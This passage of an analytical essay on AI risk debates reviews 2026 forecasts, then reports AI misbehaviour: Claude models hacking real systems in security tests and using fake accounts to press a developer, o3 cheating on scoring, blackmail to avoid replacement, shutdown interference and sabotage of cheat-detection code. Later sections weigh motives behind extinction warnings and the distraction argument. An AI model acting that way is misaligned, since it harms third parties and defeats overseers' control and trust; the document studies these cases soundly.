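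Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. He adds that this would probably kill everyone.

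But METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. A doubled pace could be the start of such an explosion, or it could be a large productivity gain that later levels off.

### Who forecast this correctly?

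Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress. Critics often say that people who worry about advanced AI believe the industry's hype, but company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic.

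Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Some specialists in AI risk also underestimated progress. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

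*AI 2027* is the scenario that critics most often compare to a novel. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam finds that the task lengths in the scenario were more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Todd and Naam can both be right, because benchmark scores and sales can rise quickly while AI still struggles with messy projects. So far, only the early chapters of *AI 2027* can be checked against events, not the ones in which AI takes over.

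Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many concern benchmarks, which developers work hard to beat. AI has so far had no large effect on economic output or employment, as most of the cautious forecasters expected.

### What Claude models did on real systems

The argument that AI is dangerous depends on both greater capability and systems that do things nobody intended. In 2026, several systems did unintended things on other people's computers.

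Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had removed the safeguards that normally limit Claude's use for hacking.

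Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that one model stole credentials and another uploaded malicious software that 15 systems downloaded. An older model kept attacking after suspecting that its target was real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

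It is hard to say how often this happens. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them, or about one run in 23,500. But Anthropic had selected runs in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, not only runs in which it did, so the rate among models with a live connection could be far higher.

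The first review also missed a batch of tests that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The company found no other case as severe, though it was using its own product to help check that product.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw such behaviour much more often in a smaller test. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake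 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but this case is more worrying than the other four because the model deceived a person.

Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had detected that they were being tested. If they had detected it, the better results would be weak evidence of how they behave at other times.

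Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender reject the idea that any model "went rogue". In their article *「超知能」近づく？*, in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, they argue that the hacking incidents were security failures and that talk of rogue models shifts the blame from companies to their products. Anthropic accepts part of this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

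Gebru and Bender are right that Anthropic is responsible for the tests it ran and the model it trained. But a configuration error cannot explain the AISI case, where the testers chose to allow internet access. The problem is not limited to one developer either. METR has investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These cases support the misalignment argument's claim that capable agents sometimes do serious things nobody intended. They give much less support to the claim that agents will seek power. According to Anthropic, the Claude models were trying to complete the task the testers had set.

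### Cheating

Cheating is a milder form of the same problem and much more common. In June 2025 METR reported that o3, then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model, had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. On a larger set of software tasks it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts, perhaps because it usually could not see how METR would score them.

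The coin-collecting agent described earlier had learned the wrong goal. Confusion is a poorer explanation for o3's cheating. When METR asked the model ten times whether its cheating was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. These answers do not prove what caused the cheating, but the model evidently had access to the information that it was breaking the rules.

A model that learns to cheat can also start misbehaving in other ways. In a November 2025 experiment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming exercises that they knew it could exploit. After learning to cheat, the model misbehaved more on unrelated tests. When they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

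The researchers then changed the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable during the exercises. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests the model had been learning something broader than a programming trick, such as how to act like an agent that breaks rules. The researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

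### Are the alarming tests just stories?

Many of the best-known results come from tests where researchers wrote a story and gave the model a part in it. In one from June 2025, Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from several other developers did so in about 80%.

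A language model learns by predicting how texts continue, and most readers could predict how this scenario would continue. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged the problem and compared it to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown early in a play must later go off. They had also deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were impressed by striking anecdotes and saw human abilities in their animals. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied recordings and found that Nim was often copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI work, including anecdotes,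 missing control conditions, vague theory and language that assumes the model has intentions. They wanted the research to continue with better experiments.

This objection has good replies, though none fully answers it. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. A model that was performing for its testers should not show that pattern. However, the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not assign its belief at random, so some other difference between the runs could explain the gap.

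Better controls can also settle particular disputes. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that o3 often interfered with a shutdown so that it could finish a set of mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. They told the model clearly that the shutdown took priority, and the interference stopped. The first result had overstated the problem, but when Palisade ran more versions of the test, some models still interfered even when explicitly told not to.

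Another reply is that a model can be dangerous even when it is play-acting. If the model has access to real email, it makes little difference to the victim whether it was acting out a plot. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but a 96% blackmail rate in a scenario built to invite blackmail is almost no evidence of the rate in an ordinary office.

The objection has little force against the cheating that METR recorded, because nobody had given o3 a villain's role. It also mostly fails for the hacking incidents, in which the models attacked real systems and discounted signs that they were real. The models' instructions did describe a simulation, so a defender of the objection could say that they thought they were playing a game. But an agent that can mistake a real company for part of an exercise is unsafe whatever it was trying to do.

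### Can stories cause the behaviour they describe?

Fiction about AI may influence how real AI systems behave, an effect neither side expected when the argument began. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, including novels, film summaries and essays about AI risk. Developers then train it to answer as an AI assistant. If much of what it has learned about AI systems involves betrayal, it may be more likely to act that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

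In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI increased it by a smaller amount. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

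This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the training data. But the models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also only had to choose an answer, not carry out a task. And since the added documents were artificial, the experiment cannot show how much *The Terminator* or Yudkowsky's essays contribute.

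In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, a commercial model, Anthropic said an early version sometimes produced details from a fictional scenario that its researchers had used to study deceptive AI. Transcripts of that study had ended up in the training data, and the model had learned from them, in a small way, to imitate deceptive AI.

The possibility that frightening stories make AI worse gives critics of science fiction a new argument. But a model that sabotages its operators because of novels in its training data is still dangerous. If stories turned out to be a main cause of such behavior, the problem might be easier to solve than pessimists fear, because developers can change the training data more easily than they can stop cheating from sometimes earning a higher score.

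### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this evidence and still doubt that what it shows will lead to catastrophe. They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a system has to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. A system that misread instructions as badly as Bostrom's paperclip machine would therefore prove useless long before it controlled a factory. They also expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, which gives people time to find and correct faults.

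In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan apply this view to the events of 2026. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's failed test designs and Naam's figures fit that description, as does the fact that the economy has changed far less than benchmark scores have.

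Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but a developer can use its latest model the day it finishes training, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow AI research. The hacking incidents also cast doubt on the idea that people wait for proof of reliability, because testers connected models to the internet with the models' safeguards removed, once by mistake and once on purpose. On the other hand, the testers discovered what had happened and changed their procedures, which is the kind of gradual correction that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

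### What nobody has observed

No developer, government or outside investigator has publicly reported an AI system trying to take control of a country, or keeping itself running outside a test environment after people tried to stop it. Nor has anyone reported mass deaths caused by a system its operators could not control. The claim that misaligned agents will permanently disempower humanity therefore still rests on argument.

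The public record is incomplete because companies decide what to release. METR has seen more than the public has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

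No AI system has attempted a takeover, which is reassuring about present systems but is weak evidence about future ones. Yudkowsky and others argue that a capable misaligned system would wait until it could win, so its good behaviour beforehand would not show that it was aligned. That is logically possible, but it also means pessimists cannot count good behaviour as evidence for their view.

Current systems probably could not carry out a takeover. It would presumably require months of work against people trying to prevent it, while the best public models complete tasks that take a person 27 hours about half the time. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in just under two years. Naam's figures suggest that models would reach the same length on messy, real-world work considerably later.

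## Whose interests do extinction warnings serve?

AI companies hold much of the evidence about dangerous AI, and their current and former staff give many of the warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Critics on the left and accelerationists both asked who stood to gain from the warnings.

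Critics on the left think extinction warnings advertise AI companies' products and excuse what the companies are doing now. Accelerationists think the companies issue the warnings because they want governments to pass rules that will crush smaller rivals.

### Warnings as advertising

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. An investor who hears that a system could overpower humanity may conclude that it could also do most office work, and pay more for a share of the company. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), Mulgan adds that technology leaders have to stress AI's power to raise capital. But he argues that if AI is that powerful, private companies are hardly the right ones to guide it, so a warning that attracts investors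 may attract regulators too.

Some versions of the charge don't depend on anyone lying. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside what the executives believe and argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Even if companies would like the warnings to divert attention, that doesn't show that they do.

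In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology, and quotes Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Company leaders did fairly well in Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, but predicting benchmark scores is a different skill from predicting extinction, and training language models teaches people little about how governments respond to a crisis.

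If the warnings worked as advertising, we would expect AI companies' valuations to rise after them and the companies to warn most when raising money. Internal documents describing the warnings as marketing would be stronger evidence. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. That is weak evidence against the simplest version of the theory, since other news also moves share prices and a reputation for building powerful systems could still pay off over several years.

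Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He thinks the danger lets people who consider themselves conscientious justify building AI, because they conclude that they must build it before someone reckless does. This is more plausible than a marketing plot, because people who decide that AI is too dangerous to build won't end up running AI companies. Those who decide to build it first might, and the industry would then be full of leaders who sincerely fear their own product, even if nobody had used fear to sell it.

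### Warnings as a weapon against rivals

Accelerationists allege regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's interest instead of the public's. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. If every new model needed $20 million of safety tests, a company with $50 billion in sales could easily afford them, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank could not compete.

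David Sacks has made this charge most prominently. In September he told CBS News that the fear of AI was becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Money or messages linking Coxon to a company that gained from the resignation would support that suggestion. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product causes, and opposes a system of government approval.

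His challenge is an unreliable test of sincerity because an honest company could fail it. A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a competitor it trusts less, so a frightened company, like a cynical one, would ask for rules that bind everyone.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a debate in October 2013 in which Dario Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. A wish to protect Anthropic from competitors cannot explain beliefs he held years before he founded it, though it may affect what he now proposes to do about the risk.

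Sacks has a stronger case on open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he says Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition" and that treating Chinese open models as tainted would hurt American start-ups that build on them. Restrictions on free substitutes would help a company that sells access to its models. But that dispute was over whether the Chinese developers had stolen intellectual property. It shows that Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions, but not that it uses extinction warnings as a pretext for them.

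### What the companies lobbied for

If the companies were using fear to shut out competitors, they would support rules that are expensive for small developers and oppose exempting those developers. The best evidence that they do is the May 2023 Senate testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the government should license the most powerful models. But he also said the rules should not burden smaller companies. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

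In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI opposed the bill, although Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups, few of which could have afforded to train a model that it covered.

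Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, in 2025. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so large companies could not easily use it to drive out small competitors. The companies that warn about extinction have mostly lobbied for light rules or for rules that apply to themselves.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

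In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to suspend a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal court first. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights. Independent evaluators would check the models, and the companies they checked could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

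Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, lists several ways Anthropic's version is weaker. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they would be tempted to compete by offering the easiest inspection. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The Commerce Department could never set standards for safe models, even as AI changed. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

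Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that its thresholds came from California law and that courts should apply a real standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. He also promised to rewrite its section on state laws. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously, but thinks the government must be able to halt a dangerous model first and argue later, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. He concludes that Anthropic seems to have put its business interests first.

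The leak is bad evidence for Sacks's theory. A company trying to keep out competitors would want strict licensing and expensive inspections, and this draft had neither. Weak rules can also be a form of capture, and the draft fits that description much better because it would have replaced state laws with a federal standard that was hard to enforce and hard to strengthen.

It also partly supports Mulgan's complaint that Silicon Valley talks endlessly about risk while blocking anyone from acting on it. Hashim's more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. Anthropic could fear both AI and the government, but lawmakers still have good reason to be more suspicious of its proposals for how it should be regulated than of its claim that AI is dangerous.

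### People with less to gain

Warnings from people who don't profit from AI are harder to explain as marketing or lobbying. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and so takes a side in this dispute, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

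Alexander concludes that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside, but he gives no separate survey figures for the two groups to support this. The survey does show that concern is common among researchers with little to gain from a higher valuation for OpenAI. People who answer such surveys may be more interested in the subject than people who ignore them, and many academics hope for jobs or grants from the industry, but neither problem means that companies coordinated the answers.

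Others gave up money or jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Alexander also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as experts unaffiliated with a major AI company. That is right about Bengio, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak more freely, so he belongs with those who left.

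People who leave can gain attention, admirers and a new career in advocacy. These are real rewards, though for most people they would have to be large to make up for giving up $2 million. The departures are good evidence that the people who left meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they were right, because people have given up fortunes for false beliefs.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres look for the interest behind the warnings in an ideology. The letters of TESCREAL stand for seven overlapping movements:

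- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings with technology
- Extropianism, the strand whose email list the young Yudkowsky joined
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to Vinge's singularity
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through space
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways to help others
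- longtermism

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) summarise an argument that Gebru and Torres published in 2024. Gebru and Torres describe the bundle as a second wave of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that the later movements inherited the first wave's ideas about IQ and ranking people by intelligence, and that most of their supporters hope for a superintelligence more rational than any human. In their account, these supporters also fear it, because a technology that could create a paradise could also destroy everyone. Gebru and Torres think this threat drives believers to build the technology first.

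In their view, pessimists and accelerationists are therefore related, since both expect superintelligence to bring either salvation or ruin. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White similarly argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both take the arrival of superhuman AI for granted, can justify nearly anything their followers want to do, and are convenient for people who are getting rich from technology. She also points out that Marc Andreessen's manifesto lists Nick Land, who has openly advocated eugenics, among its "patron saints".

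Some of the history is accurate. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s.

But the fear of machines taking over is older than the bundle. Samuel Butler wrote his letter to the *Press* twenty years before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics". Hinton and Bengio came to the subject through neural networks. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the thesis ignores transhumanism's left-wing tradition and treats a loose set of movements as something like a conspiracy. Effective altruists, for example, have given large sums to fight malaria, which does not help bring about a superintelligence.

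Rejecting an idea because its originators held bad views would also be the genetic fallacy. Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists, and they created much of modern statistics. Researchers now use their methods to show that AI systems discriminate by race.

The thesis is more useful as a reason to examine the field's values. Silva and Oduro argue that people who worry only about threats to the whole species will not count harm to Black people as a catastrophe, however severe. Readers can check this against what safety researchers study and what companies' safety policies cover, without tracing where anyone's ideas came from.

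### What a motive can establish

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and then hears a warning from an AI executive. If 80% of executives would give the warning when the danger was real and 60% when it wasn't, the estimate should rise only to about 13%. Now suppose the warning comes instead from a researcher who gave up a fortune to make it. If 20% of researchers would do this when the danger was real and only 5% when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 31%.

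These percentages are invented, but they show how much suspicion can justify. An executive who would issue the same warning whether or not it was true gives listeners no information, so the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall. Proving that every warning from an AI company was a sales pitch would not show that AI was safe. Several warnings are also weaker evidence if they come from friends who have read the same books, and this is a better reason to discount agreement among insiders than the claim that they are lying.

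People's motives for making an argument don't affect whether it is sound. o3 cheated on METR's tests regardless of what METR's staff hoped to find, and anyone can examine the five steps of the misalignment argument without knowing who proposed them. In practice, an argument's soundness is hard to separate from its proponents' motives when a company controls the evidence, as Anthropic does with the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

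Seymour's best argument is that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who speak of its "goals" are only describing regular behaviour. He thinks they go wrong when they treat these descriptions as causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This would weaken the case for catastrophe even if every AI company were honest. The hacking incidents are a partial answer. Claude models stole credentials while trying to finish a test, so a system can adopt new aims as steps towards an assigned one, whatever is going on inside it. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether it would ever adopt self-preservation in the same way.

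Accelerationists have interests too. Andreessen's firm and Sacks have invested heavily in technology companies, and strict rules could reduce the value of those investments. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Critics of the industry have less money at stake, but Bender has co-written a book against AI hype, Gebru's institute depends on funders, and magazines need readers.

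Gebru also lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Anyone who trusts Coxon more because of what he gave up should trust her more for the same reason, even though they warn about different things. Accelerationists can point to fewer people who have lost something for their views, because arguing for faster AI rarely costs anyone in the industry money. They may still be right, but their arguments are better evidence of that than their confidence is.

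## Do extinction warnings draw attention and law away from present harms?

A warning about extinction, even if it is sincere and correct, could do damage if it left journalists, voters and legislators with less time to deal with fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. This complaint, the Distraction Argument, is a claim about cause and effect, so it should be judged by what people worry about and what legislatures do once extinction is in the news.

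### The argument at its best

The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, published a few weeks after the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. The AI Now Institute, a New York centre that studies AI's social effects, reproduces the main passage in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors thought that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also thought it lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

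In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie add that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one alarming topic can take over a public debate.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues complain that catastrophe "sells too well", because the harms AI already does look trivial beside the end of humanity. Their longer paper, *AI and the falling sky* (2024), lists such harms, including biased decisions, invented facts, misinformation and breaches of privacy. In one study they cite, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on the patient's race or gender. They also note that William MacAskill, a philosopher who popularised longtermism, accepts that it favours moving resources from present problems to the prevention of existential risk. For some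 longtermists, then, drawing some resources away from present harms would be deliberate.

Jecker and colleagues still want people to take existential risk from AI seriously. They ask for a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in AI's benefits and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic describes a near miss that CNN had reported. An American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely said the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic thinks error-prone AI could start a war between nuclear powers long before any machine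 outsmarts people, and that the fixation on superintelligence makes everyone forget this. He doesn't dismiss superintelligence itself.

None of these writers measured attention, and Marcetic's own sources are slight evidence against his claim. CNN published the ship story on 18 September, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran the reports he cites on AI in education the same month, when the argument over extinction was at its height. Editors were still running such stories, though they might have run more in a quieter month.

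### Four alleged effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the Distraction Argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation.
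- It lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on bills about future AI.

The other premise links these effects to the conclusion: if they occur, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also accept that executives are prominent, but point out that rich industries usually dominate policy discussions, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by downplaying risks.

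They find little sign that companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content the same year he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks.

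They also reject the premise that attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. They concede that some distraction could happen, especially if companies talked only about abstract future systems and played down present harms. Priorities can also conflict. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the larger danger.

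They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. That is fair, but the argument could still be true, and for most of the effects they offer a rival explanation without testing which is right. For example, executives might have dominated policy discussions even without the warnings and still have gained more influence from them. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the group has a stake in the answer.

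Some supporters of the Distraction Argument are technology executives. Nick Clegg made it while he was president of global affairs at Meta, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay on limited attention, is a vice president at Google. If talk of extinction reliably shielded technology companies from regulation, their executives would have little reason to complain about it.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

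The claim that present harms look trivial beside extinction is the easiest part of the argument to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

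They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

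Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance.

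| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
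| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

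One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold of .05. The third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. It deserves more weight because it had more participants, and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

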